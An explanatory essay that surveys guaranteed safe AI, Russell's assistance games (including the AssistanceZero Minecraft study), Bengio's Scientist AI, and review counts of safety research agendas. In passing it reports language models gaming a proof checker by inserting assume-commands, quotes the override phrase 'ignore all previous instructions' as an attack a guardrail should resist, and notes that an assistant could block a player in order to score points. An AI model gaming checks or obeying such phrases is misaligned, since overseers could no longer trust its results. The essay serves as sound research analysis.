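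Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced both a lock design formally proven to resist mechanical picking and at least three physical locks built to it. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys. If the locks exist, experts with access to the design have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Goldhaber wins if they make a serious attempt and fail.

The lock is a good test because it is much simpler than an AI system, yet the participants soon ran into the specification problem. One asked whether a special device would count as picking the lock if it opened it without damage in a way no traditional lockpicker would expect. They assumed it would, unless the device was something like a robot arm that took the key from its owner's pocket. Another described a false key whose cuts adjust electronically until they fit. Omohundro answered with an example of what he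 means by designing for verification. In an ordinary lock, the part that the key touches also checks whether the key is right, so a lockpicker can feel for clues. He would separate these two functions so that nothing an attacker could reach would contain any information about the correct key.

At these odds, Goldhaber should expect to profit if he puts his chance of winning above one in eleven, or about 9%. He later reported that his estimate had dropped below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had, but he did not concede. The first deadline is the end of December 2026. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, that will be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible. It will be better evidence that few people took up the idea, since the project is cheap and well publicised.

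### Bengio and the paper he signed

Bengio, one of the signatories, made the strongest statement against formal specifications of harm. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that research on AI that is safe by design is really important, but that the dominant approach needs a formula for harm, which gives 1 if a harmful event happens and 0 if not. He called writing such a formula "essentially impossible" in domains that involve humans and society, and thought it would be foolish to require one.

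Two years earlier, Dalrymple, Bengio and their colleagues had been more hopeful. They admitted that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, but pointed to existing theoretical proposals, including work by their co-author Joe Halpern. They also suggested using several specifications at once, or giving each a probability, in case no single one was adequate.

Bengio has moved away from Tegmark and Omohundro's plan more clearly than from the 2024 paper. He described the rival approach as seeking a 100% guarantee, which the 2024 definition does not require. That definition also allows an estimated limit on risk where nobody can define the harm. His guardrail uses several interpretations of an ordinary sentence and applies more caution when they disagree, which is similar to giving each specification a probability. He has, however, given up hope that people will write the specification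 in mathematics.

For the forwarding program, Bengio's guardrail could at least attempt the internet claim, using accounts of past crashes to estimate the chance that a given message would cause another. It wouldn't need a list of every server, but it would probably miss the server that crashes on 29 February if nobody had written about it. Its answer would also come from a large neural network, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro would trust only a small proof checker, though their approach requires someone to write a specification.

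Russell's position is also awkward, because he argues that people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly, yet he has called for computers that refuse to run software without a proof of safety. The two views are compatible if the proof covers only a few things that a system must never do. Ammann makes the general point that it is easier to say which states a system must avoid than to describe everything people want. Specifying those states becomes harder when they involve people, which is where Bengio gave up on formulas.

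### Securing infrastructure first

The narrower claims are much stronger. If programmers can state a property precisely, and it depends mainly on code they can inspect, a proof can rule out a whole class of failures, which testing cannot. People have already proved the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system core, though Tegmark and Omohundro say that this took a gargantuan effort. AI could greatly reduce that effort. Ammann adds that this would favour defenders, because a proof that no bug of a certain kind exists helps only them, while an AI that finds bugs is just as useful to attackers.

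Goldhaber and Omohundro expect society to replace its insecure software and hardware only after AI has caused a disaster, so they want to have designs ready by then. A commenter found this far less ambitious than the original plan, and did not see how secure voting or banking systems would stop an AI from helping someone make a bioweapon. The commenter had also worked on cryptography, where researchers took decades to define much simpler ideas of security. Omohundro replied that the modest projects were only a first stage, and that more advanced protections would need reliable hardware and software. Building in that order is reasonable engineering, but the first stage is still far from enough to control a superintelligence.

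Some supporters of formal methods now describe the benefit in similarly limited terms. The essay *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* gives the example of SSH, the software administrators use to log in to remote computers. An AI safety researcher had asked the essay's author to make sure SSH was not broken, and verifying it would be well worth doing. The essay also warns that a proof connects a program to its specification, not to the world, so a system with some verified parts will still have holes elsewhere. If an AI tricked an administrator into revealing a password, even perfectly verified login software would let it in, because its credentials would be valid.

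## What has been built and tested

Most of the arguments so far began before the systems they are about existed. Russell and his colleagues have since built an assistant that plays an assistance game, though only inside a video game, and Tegmark's group has measured how well AI can write programs that come with proofs. LawZero is still preparing its first demonstrations of Scientist AI.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

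Experiments with assistance games used to involve fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. Many researchers doubted that the approach could scale to much larger problems, because planning under uncertainty quickly becomes too hard to compute. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, tried it in Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks.

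In their task, a player builds a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, following a transparent blueprint. An assistant helps, but it cannot see the blueprint and has to infer the design from what the player does. Both gain a point for each correct change to the blocks and lose a point for each wrong one, whoever makes it. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, but the task is easier than that sounds because the blueprints came from a collection of houses that people had built. Such houses have walls and roofs, so an outline of the foundations reveals much about the rest.

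The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO could train an agent to build a house it was shown, but not to help a player build one it had to guess. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. In some versions the researchers rewarded it only for the blocks it placed itself, which helped a little. They warned that this could be dangerous because such an assistant might gain by stopping the player from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

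Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero then uses those predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing one. Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with a simulated player on houses that it had not seen in training:

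| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

After training, the network did just as well without the search, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during play. But it did need a memory of earlier moves, because when Laidlaw and colleagues removed the part of the network that keeps track of them, the assistant's contribution fell from about 25% of the house to roughly zero. This fits Russell's idea that a machine can start without knowing the goal and become useful by watching.

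### Which model of the player works

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how a player turns a blueprint into actions, using 18 recorded building sessions by five people.

Two of the eight models simulated players as almost perfect builders. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Models that only imitated the recordings were too slow, finishing about 9% in that time, because small errors accumulated. The best model, which combined imitation with some planning, finished 26% after three minutes and 75% after ten, compared with 25% and 80% for real people.

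The researchers then trained an assistant with each simulated player and tested it with all the others. A wrong model of the human made the assistants less helpful, but most were still of some use to kinds of player they had not trained with. The assistants trained with near-perfect players were the least helpful.

This is encouraging for Russell, but the experiment avoids the hardest part of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The researchers had the blueprint for every recorded session, so if a player put a stone block where the plan called for wood, the researchers knew it was a mistake and not a preference for stone. Outside the experiment, nobody has such a plan for what a person wants, whether from life or from an afternoon's work.

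### Sixteen players and four ways to build

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants in roughly the way companies train language models. One learned to predict what a player would do next and acted when it was confident, much like code-completion software. The other started from that model and learned to imitate an expert human helper, as in the supervised stage before RLHF. With the best simulated player, these assistants built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, and AssistanceZero built 26%.

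For the test with real people, 16 participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round they built it alone, with the assistant that imitated an expert, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The order varied, and nobody told them which helper was which. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Helper | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that imitated an expert | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
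| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, because the imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions with one expert, whereas AssistanceZero practised helping for about eight million steps in simulation. The study also did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, although the paper presents assistance games as an alternative to it. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF would have required people to judge single moves, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The study therefore shows that assistance games can work at this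 size, but not that they work better than RLHF, the method companies use.

The experiment also provides little evidence about shutdown. The assistant had no off switch to protect and nothing to gain by bypassing the player. Its prior over houses came from the same collection as the test houses, so it was about right. The corrections come closest to what Russell has in mind, since the assistant treated a broken block as information about the goal. But the assistant had no reason to ignore a correction, and Yudkowsky and Carey were worried about machines that do have one.

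### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues end with a plan for language models. Messages would replace moves, and the hidden goal would be a written task description. One language model would play the user and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. In a coding version, the assistant would have to pass tests that the user cannot see, which would reward it for finding bugs the user had missed. An assistant trained this way should gain little by fooling the user, because the judge is given the real task.

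*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) takes up part of this plan. It defines a conversational assistance game in which the user's intent is a statement in ordinary language, and the assistant must decide when to ask a clarifying question. Suppose someone wants a table "next Friday", and the assistant puts the chance that they mean this week at 80%. If the right booking is worth 10 and the wrong one −10, booking at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If asking always leads to the right booking but the annoyance subtracts 1, asking is worth 9, so the assistant should ask. At 98%, booking at once would be worth 9.6, so the assistant should book without asking.

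The experiments use a language model in place of the user and tell it what the user wants. This is inexpensive, but the Minecraft results are a reason for caution, since simulated players who behaved too sensibly produced the worst assistants. A model given the user's intent in writing may well answer questions more clearly than a person who is still making up their mind.

Other work from 2026 is about making the games easier to solve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn near-optimal strategies over repeated encounters. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which a person can reveal the goal with a single well-chosen action. If two actions are equally good for the task, the robot can infer the goal from which one the person chooses,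 as long as both know that the person is trying to be understood. Their test was a simple block-building example, so neither paper brings the idea much closer to use in a commercial chatbot.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that does not guess or represent what the programmer wants. It completes the programmer's text for as long as the continuation is predictable to a language model, then stops. This spares the programmer the routine lines but leaves them the design decisions, much as Russell's assistant leaves the important choices to a person. Some of the everyday benefits of assistance games may therefore be available from a simpler method, although the off-switch theorem would not apply to an assistant like this.

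### Scientist AI before its first results

LawZero's main accounts of Scientist AI report no experiments on it. The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues is a formal argument. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, which explains that paper for a wider audience, says the assumptions behind the proposal would benefit from empirical stress-testing. Bengio presented requirements for the design in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

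Larger tests may follow soon. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini.

Researchers can get evidence by fine-tuning existing language models or by training small models from scratch. Fine-tuning is cheap and would show whether the guardrail stops harmful actions in practice, but Bengio's theorem does not cover a model made this way. A small model trained from scratch could meet the theorem's conditions. However, it might be too weak to deceive anybody even if it had been trained badly, so finding no hidden goals in it would be only mildly reassuring.

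Even so, some of LawZero's predictions would be easy to test. Many attacks on chatbots rely on an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions". LawZero expects the predictor to treat this as a record of what somebody wrote, not as an order, so familiar attacks should mostly fail. It says this needs more study. Researchers could run the attacks that already work on chatbots against a fine-tuned guardrail and count how many get through.

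LawZero also expects that labelling training text as claims and facts will prevent a model from imitating it. It cites a finding by Anthropic that models trained on text about undesirable behaviour become more likely to behave that way. Researchers could test whether labels help by training two small models on the same text, labelled for only one of them. If the labels help, the model trained with them should pick up less of the behaviour. This would check a central part of the proposal for far less than the cost of a full-scale system.

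The guardrail's estimates of harm will be harder to check. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives a 55% chance that they would, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, and the system withholds it. To find out whether 30% is accurate, researchers would need to release the answer in many similar cases, which nobody should do. They will have to check the predictor on harmless events and hope that its accuracy carries over to dangerous ones.

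### Programs taken out of small networks

In 2024 Tegmark's group tested the plan to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, on 62 simple tasks such as adding two binary numbers. Their method, called MIPS, tries to describe the network's internal activity in whole numbers. It then records how each step changes those numbers, searches for a short formula that produces the same changes, and outputs a Python program.

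MIPS recovered a working program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs directly without examining a network, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. So the method extracts real algorithms without copying them from human code. But these tasks, such as sorting, are easy cases, and the result is little evidence that MIPS would work on networks that recognise faces or write essays.

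MIPS also does not test the conjecture in Tegmark's 2025 talk that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger share of what they have learned, because the network does not produce the explanation in that method. The talk's numbers came from separate work in which a language model writes verified code from a specification, rather than extracting it from a trained network.

### Writing code with a proof

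Tegmark calls this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where someone describes a program in plain English and hopes that the AI gets it right. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, collected 12,504 formal specifications in three languages that support proofs: Dafny, Lean, and Verus, which is for Rust programs.

In one task, the specification says that the program must take two strings of 0s and 1s and return a third whose value is the sum of the other two. The language model writes both the program and the proof. A checker either accepts them or returns error messages, and the model usually gets five attempts. The researchers also looked for cheating, such as inserting a command that tells the checker to assume what the model was supposed to prove. They tested nine models:

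| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus/Rust | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Tegmark quoted the higher figures in his talk. They are reasonable to use, because a checker can tell which of nine answers is right, but getting those rates requires running all nine models. He also said that success on an older and easier test had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. In that test, the program already exists and the AI only has to help prove it correct. But the 68% was for one model and the 96% was for the whole group. The best single model had reached 89%, which is still a large improvement.

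The models wrote programs easily but had more trouble with the proofs. They did worst on arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptographic software depends on. Even with ten attempts per task, all nine models together solved 48% of these tasks in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus. Bursuc and colleagues think the models did badly in Lean overall because they had learned to use it for mathematics and not for checking software.

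These scores are from September 2025 and surely understate what current models can do. Newer benchmarks are more demanding. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tests verified versions of classical algorithms in the same three languages. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, adds tasks in which the AI must complete or repair proofs inside an existing codebase, which is closer to what software engineers do.

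### Proofs became cheap

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relied on AI to find proofs that people could not find or lacked the resources to look for. AI's ability to do this was still a forecast in 2023, and the forecast has since come true for mathematics.

By April 2026, mathematicians were using AI to do in a day what had once taken weeks or months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. A few days later Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Nexus had settled nine more of Erdős's problems. Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, notes that the system wrote its proofs in full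 in Lean. For Tegmark and Omohundro, the use of Lean matters more than the fame of the problems, because a small program can check a Lean proof, so nobody has to trust the AI.

In the summer, OpenAI's model Astra solved ten major open problems in mathematics. For example, it lowered a 1978 upper bound on how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space. A Slashdot headline put the cost at $2,000, which almost certainly excludes training the model. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success.

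In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, together with a Lean version, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations unless a widely believed assumption of computer science is false. Specialists had worked on it for years. The proof is very strong evidence that AI can find difficult proofs and put them in a form that a computer can check.

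There is less evidence for software. A theorem needs only one proof, but programmers change their code all the time, and each change may need a new proof. Making proofs easier to produce would therefore matter even more in software than in mathematics. AI that can prove the Unique Games Conjecture should be able to handle many of the tasks that the models of 2025 failed, but this is inferred from mathematics and has not yet been measured on large programs.

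### What a cheap proof leaves out

To prove the Unique Games Conjecture, an AI needs a precise statement of it, which mathematicians wrote years ago and whose meaning they agree on. Nobody has written such a statement for most of what people want from AI.

The vericoding benchmark shows how easily specifications go wrong, even for small programs. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful answers and found that the specification was too weak in about 9% and a poor translation of the original in another 15%. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the AI had given a valid proof of something other than what people intended.

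Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is trivial. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A better prover would not fix this, and might find the useless program sooner. Finding it could help indirectly, because a programmer who sees the empty list will notice the gap and correct the specification. But they notice it because they already know what sorting is. If the specification is supposed to rule out harm to society, an equally bad gap may not be obvious to anyone.

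A proof also depends on its assumptions about the world. An AI might prove that a drone's control software never lets the drone exceed its 120-metre limit, provided that the altimeter is accurate to within two metres. On a hot day, an altimeter that works by air pressure can read several metres too low. The drone then breaks the limit although the theorem is still true. Someone has to measure how altimeters behave in hot weather, because proving more theorems from the same assumption, however quickly, would not correct the error.

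Making proofs easier to produce removes one of the main difficulties of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, but it does not resolve the doubts of critics such as Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson about the specification and the world model.

### How small the tests are

AssistanceZero can run in real time on a 2017 gaming graphics card. Judging by the size of its layers, its network has a few million weights, while even a small language model has a few billion. The study of its helpfulness had 16 participants, so it would have about an 85% chance of missing a serious failure that occurred in one session out of a hundred.

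Rare situations come up constantly in deployed systems. According to Be Giant, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that more than a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show possible signs of serious self-harm. If a chatbot handled one in a hundred of these conversations badly, it would fail more than 10,000 people a week. Nobody has tested an assistance game on problems like theirs, where the user may not know what they want or may want something that would hurt them.

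The vericoding benchmark, by contrast, tested models that people were already using. Its programs are small, typically under 100 lines, while the software that runs a bank or a phone has millions. Tegmark said in 2025 that his group was verifying Signal, the encrypted messaging service, and that it would be the first messaging app with a formal proof. Verifying Signal would be a much better test of the approach than another set of short exercises, since many people rely on it and attackers have good reasons to try to break it.

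## Papers, researchers and survey answers counted

Russell and Tegmark each co-wrote the main experimental papers on their own proposals, so measuring how many other people took up the ideas requires counting papers and researchers across the field. The most detailed count is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series by the consultancy Arb Research. It sorts about 800 papers and forum posts from the year to 30 November 2025 into roughly 70 research agendas. For most agendas it also gives a guess at the number of researchers in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which add part-time work together.

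### A small share of the field

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan comes under guaranteed safe AI in this list. The other rows show some of the empirical agendas:

| Agenda | Papers and posts listed | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | 5 | No estimate |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 5 | 10–100 |
| Scientist AI | 2 | 1–10 |
| Red-teaming | 57 | More than 100 |
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering | 33 | 100–200 |
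| AI control | 22 | 5–50 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 17 | 10–100 |
| Emergent misalignment | 17 | 10–50 |
| Post-training alignment | 16 | More than 500 |
| Safeguards | 6 | More than 100 |

Red-teamers attack current models to see what goes wrong. Interpretability includes sparse coding, which breaks a network's activity into separate features that people can label, and reverse engineering, which tries to work out the algorithm the network is running. Researchers in AI control look for ways to get useful work out of a model that may be working against them. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Safeguards are the filters and monitors that companies put around a finished model.

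The three proposals account for 12 of the 800 or so items, about 1.5%. Sparse coding alone has nearly four times as many.

The FTE ranges are so wide that some comparisons are nearly useless. Reverse engineering might have the same number of people as guaranteed safe AI (100 each) or twenty times as many (200 against 10). The gap with post-training is more certain, because the highest guesses for guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI add up to 110 people, less than a quarter of the lowest guess for post-training. The reviewers qualified the post-training figure with "in some sense", presumably because most of these people work in company teams where making a model safe and making it useful are largely the same job.

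The number of papers is also a poor guide to the number of people. More than 100 people work on safeguards, but the reviewers list only six papers, since engineers who build filters for a company have little reason to publish. AI control has 22 papers from at most 50 people. The five papers on assistance games alone therefore don't prove that few people work on the subject, but it seems unlikely that many do so without publishing, since no company is known to be building a product on assistance games.

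### What the reviewers missed

The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. They searched for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and went through the work of about 120 safety researchers. They then used a language model to filter more than 3,000 links, found that it systematically left things out, and went over the results by hand. They warn readers not to treat a paper's absence as strong evidence that it is unimportant.

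The figure of five for guaranteed safe AI is probably too low, because this kind of search finds only people who think of themselves as safety researchers. It would miss someone who presents a better way to verify software at a programming-languages conference without using the phrase "AI safety", even though that work may help Tegmark and Omohundro's plan a great deal.

The figure for assistance games is also too low. The entry omits at least three 2025 papers on the off-switch game: Neth's on misleading answers, one that treats the off switch as a signalling game, and Nayebi's on putting a machine's objectives in strict order. Some may be in the separate entries on corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or switch off a system. Adding all three would raise the count from five to eight, which is a large proportional increase but still far below 44.

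A commenter from AE Studio, a consultancy that also does safety research, found that three of the titles listed for its work did not exist, though the links led to real papers. One listed critique did not exist either. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible. The reviewers told another reader that they had written the text themselves and used language models only for limited tasks. They have since corrected the titles. The mistake was careless, but it has little bearing on the three proposals, because their best-known papers in the list are real.

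It matters more that one of the two papers under Scientist AI was put there by mistake. Judging by its subtitle, *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, is about "AI scientist systems", meaning software that automates research, and is related to Bengio's design only in name. The other paper is Bengio's own, so the reviewers found no paper by anyone else that built on Scientist AI.

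Some people also appear under more than one research programme. Russell is named under both assistance games and guaranteed safe AI. The reviewers put LawZero, Bengio's organisation, under guaranteed safe AI, but name only Bengio and one colleague, Younesse Kaddar, under Scientist AI. The estimate of 1–10 people for Scientist AI may therefore leave out some of Bengio's staff.

### Changes since 2022

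Assistance games looked more prominent when the field was smaller. The 2022 guide *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* gives Russell's centre its own entry and lists improving CIRL, the original name for assistance games, first among the centre's approaches. Other entries were for groups of three or four people, and Anthropic had only about 35 technical staff. Russell's programme was one of a handful that a newcomer could join.

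Arb's first edition came out in 2023, a few months after Tegmark and Omohundro's paper. The reviewers guessed that one person was working on the paper's plan, and added two question marks to the figure. They estimated that about five people were working on a similar plan by David Dalrymple and hoped the two plans would merge, which roughly happened in the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI. The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, estimates that 10–50 people were working on the combined agenda, including Bengio's work. The estimate a year later was 10–100, so the agenda has probably grown, but the ranges are too wide to show by how much.

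For assistance games, the two editions are hardly comparable. The 2024 entry also covered reward learning and gave an estimate of "10+". Judging by their titles, none of its five papers was about an assistance game. One of them, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, appears in the 2025 edition under "RL safety", which has 11 papers and 20–70 people. The 2025 entry for assistance games also lists five papers, but the reviewers had replaced all five from 2024.

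Much of the movement in the estimates is noise. The estimates for post-training were about 1,000 people in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024 and more than 500 in 2025. The last figure does not mean that half the workforce left, because the companies were growing fast that year.

The total number of links rose from about 200 to 300 and then to 800. The reviewers attribute this to a more thorough search and to growth in the field, which they put at around 20% a year. At that rate 300 links would have become 360, so nearly all of the rise to 800 came from searching more thoroughly or including more. Shares are therefore safer to compare than totals. In 2024 the reviewers listed three items under guaranteed safe AI, including Bengio's, or about 1% of the links. In 2025 they listed seven under guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI together, again about 1%, so the much more thorough search did not uncover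 a larger following.

The 2024 edition appeared on 29 December and the next one in December 2025, so a count for 2026 may appear within weeks. It should include several new papers on assistance games and LawZero's two main papers on Scientist AI, and it will show whether anyone outside LawZero has started to build on those two.

### Agendas that spread faster

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and several co-authors, came out in February 2025, only nine months before the 2025 count ended, so its proposal had little time to attract followers. But the first paper on emergent misalignment, by Jan Betley and colleagues, came out the same month. Although Betley was far less well known than Bengio, by the end of November the reviewers could list 17 papers and posts on emergent misalignment, with 15 different first authors.

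Time is therefore not the main explanation. Betley and colleagues had found something surprising in models that other researchers already had. Those researchers could fine-tune a model to check the result, or try another kind of bad behaviour. One of the 17 papers is called *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*. Bengio's paper described a system that did not exist yet, so researchers who wanted to contribute would have had to help work out the theory or build the system.

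Another useful comparison is AI control, which the safety organisation Redwood Research proposed in 2023, the year of Bengio's first essay and Tegmark and Omohundro's paper. The 2024 edition lists nine people working on control. The 2025 edition has 22 items on it, including several from the British government's AI Security Institute. Control researchers also run experiments on existing models.

These comparisons could be unfair if theory always attracts fewer people than experiments. Steven Byrnes's agenda is a closer match to Scientist AI, because it also starts from theory and concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built. Byrnes studies how the brain produces social instincts and whether something similar could work in AI. The reviewers estimate that 1–5 people work on this agenda and list six outputs. At least three of the outputs are by other people, who were not necessarily following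 Byrnes, because the reviewers group work by topic. Scientist AI was about the same size, with 1–10 people and one paper.

The two agendas differ much more in their number of funders. The reviewers name one for Byrnes, the Astera Institute, and six for Scientist AI, including the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA. On this evidence, Bengio's reputation brought in money sooner than it brought in researchers. The money may bring in researchers later, since LawZero was only about six months old when the count ended.

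The reviewers classify each agenda by how hard it assumes alignment to be. They put both guaranteed safe AI and reverse engineering in the worst-case group, and reverse engineering has at least 100 people. Many researchers worried about the worst case have chosen to study neural networks rather than replace them, so the small numbers can't be explained by saying that most researchers are optimists who see no need for strong guarantees.

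### Who writes the follow-up papers

Four of the five papers under assistance games share an author with the original 2016 paper. Russell and Anca Dragan worked on AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant. Russell also co-wrote *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, and Dragan co-wrote the other two. The fifth paper, Madhava Gaikwad's *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, seems from its title to have a more general subject.

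Dragan's other two papers also move away from Russell's proposal, in which the central aim is for the machine to work out what people want. One is *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, and the other describes the coding assistant that does not guess what the programmer wants. That leaves two papers in the list that are clearly about assistance games, and Russell is an author of both.

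Russell's centre, CHAI, has kept the subject going for years. Its *Progress Report* for the year after ChatGPT's release lists publications on assistance games first, ahead of those on recommender systems. The centre's own output is weak evidence that anyone else has taken up the subject. The papers by Neth and Nayebi that the reviewers left out are better evidence, because both researchers thought the off-switch game was worth arguing with or improving. There are few papers like these, but people are still writing them ten years after the first paper.

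Guaranteed safe AI has a wider set of authors. Two of its five items share an author with the 2024 paper. Tegmark worked on the vericoding benchmark, and Tan Zhi-Xuan on SafePlanBench, which tests the approach on agents based on language models. The other three are Quinn Dougherty's essay on formal methods, a report on a workshop held for the US National Science Foundation, and a set of tools for writing and verifying code with AI. Outsiders are clearly interested, but Dougherty's essay is partly a warning against expecting too much, and the workshop report is not research that extends the plan. The tools come closest to extending it, though they would also be useful to programmers who had never heard of the plan.

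The lists also include other work by the people who made the proposals. Tegmark is a named author on four papers under reverse engineering and sparse coding, including one on how language models use trigonometry to add numbers. Only one paper under guaranteed safe AI is from his group. This is consistent with the 2023 plan, which needs tools for extracting what a network has learned. But most readers of those four papers will be interpretability researchers who want to understand networks and don't intend to replace them with verified code. Russell also has a paper under reverse engineering, on how language models draw conclusions from facts they learned in fine-tuning. It is not surprising that other researchers publish so much on the empirical agendas when the proposers' own groups do too.

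### Who argued with the proposals

Guaranteed safe AI drew criticism from influential people in the field. The reviewers name four critics: the blogger Zvi, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, Andrew Dickson, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Gleave and Greenblatt hold senior positions in organisations that run experiments on current models, so the proposal reached the researchers it was meant to persuade, although it did not persuade them.

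The list of critics is no more reliable than the lists of papers. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, names the critiques by Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive she knows of. Only Dickson is also on the reviewers' list. A reader of the 2024 edition complained that Gleave had given no detailed reasons and that another listed critique, a comment by Nate Soares, was really a summary of Dalrymple's plan. The reviewers dropped Soares in 2025 but kept Gleave.

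The reviewers write that critiques of Scientist AI are "hard to find". They suggest a comment by Raymond Douglas, a discussion between Holden Karnofsky and Soares, and perhaps "Predict-O-Matic", Abram Demski's story about a prediction machine whose forecasts change what happens. The story raises a real problem for Bengio, but Demski published it in 2019, four years before Bengio proposed anything.

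This is a remarkable result for a proposal by the most cited living scientist. The reviewers looked for critiques in Google Scholar's lists of citing papers and in links on LessWrong. If many of the papers that cite Bengio's had engaged closely with its argument, the reviewers should have found some of them, so most of the citations were probably just polite mentions. However, the reviewers had little time for each entry, and they say their coverage of critiques is likely to be severely lacking.

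The small number of critiques doesn't necessarily mean that researchers agreed with Bengio. Researchers argue most about methods that they or their colleagues use, because the answer affects what they do next. For example, the reviewers list at least seven critiques of reverse engineering, which more than 100 people work on. Someone who never expected to work on Scientist AI had no particular reason to write down its flaws. The theorem in the July 2026 paper gives critics more to examine.

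In a third case, assistance games, the only critique the reviewers link to is a summary of earlier statements of the problem. Yudkowsky, Carey and others had made the main objections years before, and by 2025 the argument had largely ended without either side winning.

### What people work on and what they believe

None of these figures is a poll. The reviewers asked 50 technical safety researchers to check the parts of the draft closest to their expertise for mistakes, but nobody had to say which agendas were the most promising. The headcounts don't show which agendas researchers favour either, because people also choose their work by where the jobs are and what they are trained to do.

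Rohin Shah, for example, admires assistance games but does not work on them. Shah might well rate them highly in a survey about frameworks, but the 2025 edition names Shah under chain-of-thought monitoring and tests for scheming, not under assistance games. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the 2016 paper, appears under assistance games, but the 2024 edition also names Hadfield-Menell under latent adversarial training, in which one model interferes with another's internal state to bring out dangerous behaviour.

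The opposite mismatch also occurs, because many people work on methods they do not expect to be enough. *AI in 2025*, an essay published alongside the review, describes the world's actual strategy as a stack of techniques "everyone admits are individually weak". Bengio, Russell and Tegmark have been saying something close to that for years. A researcher can agree with them and still work on post-training if the alternatives look too slow or too unlikely to work.

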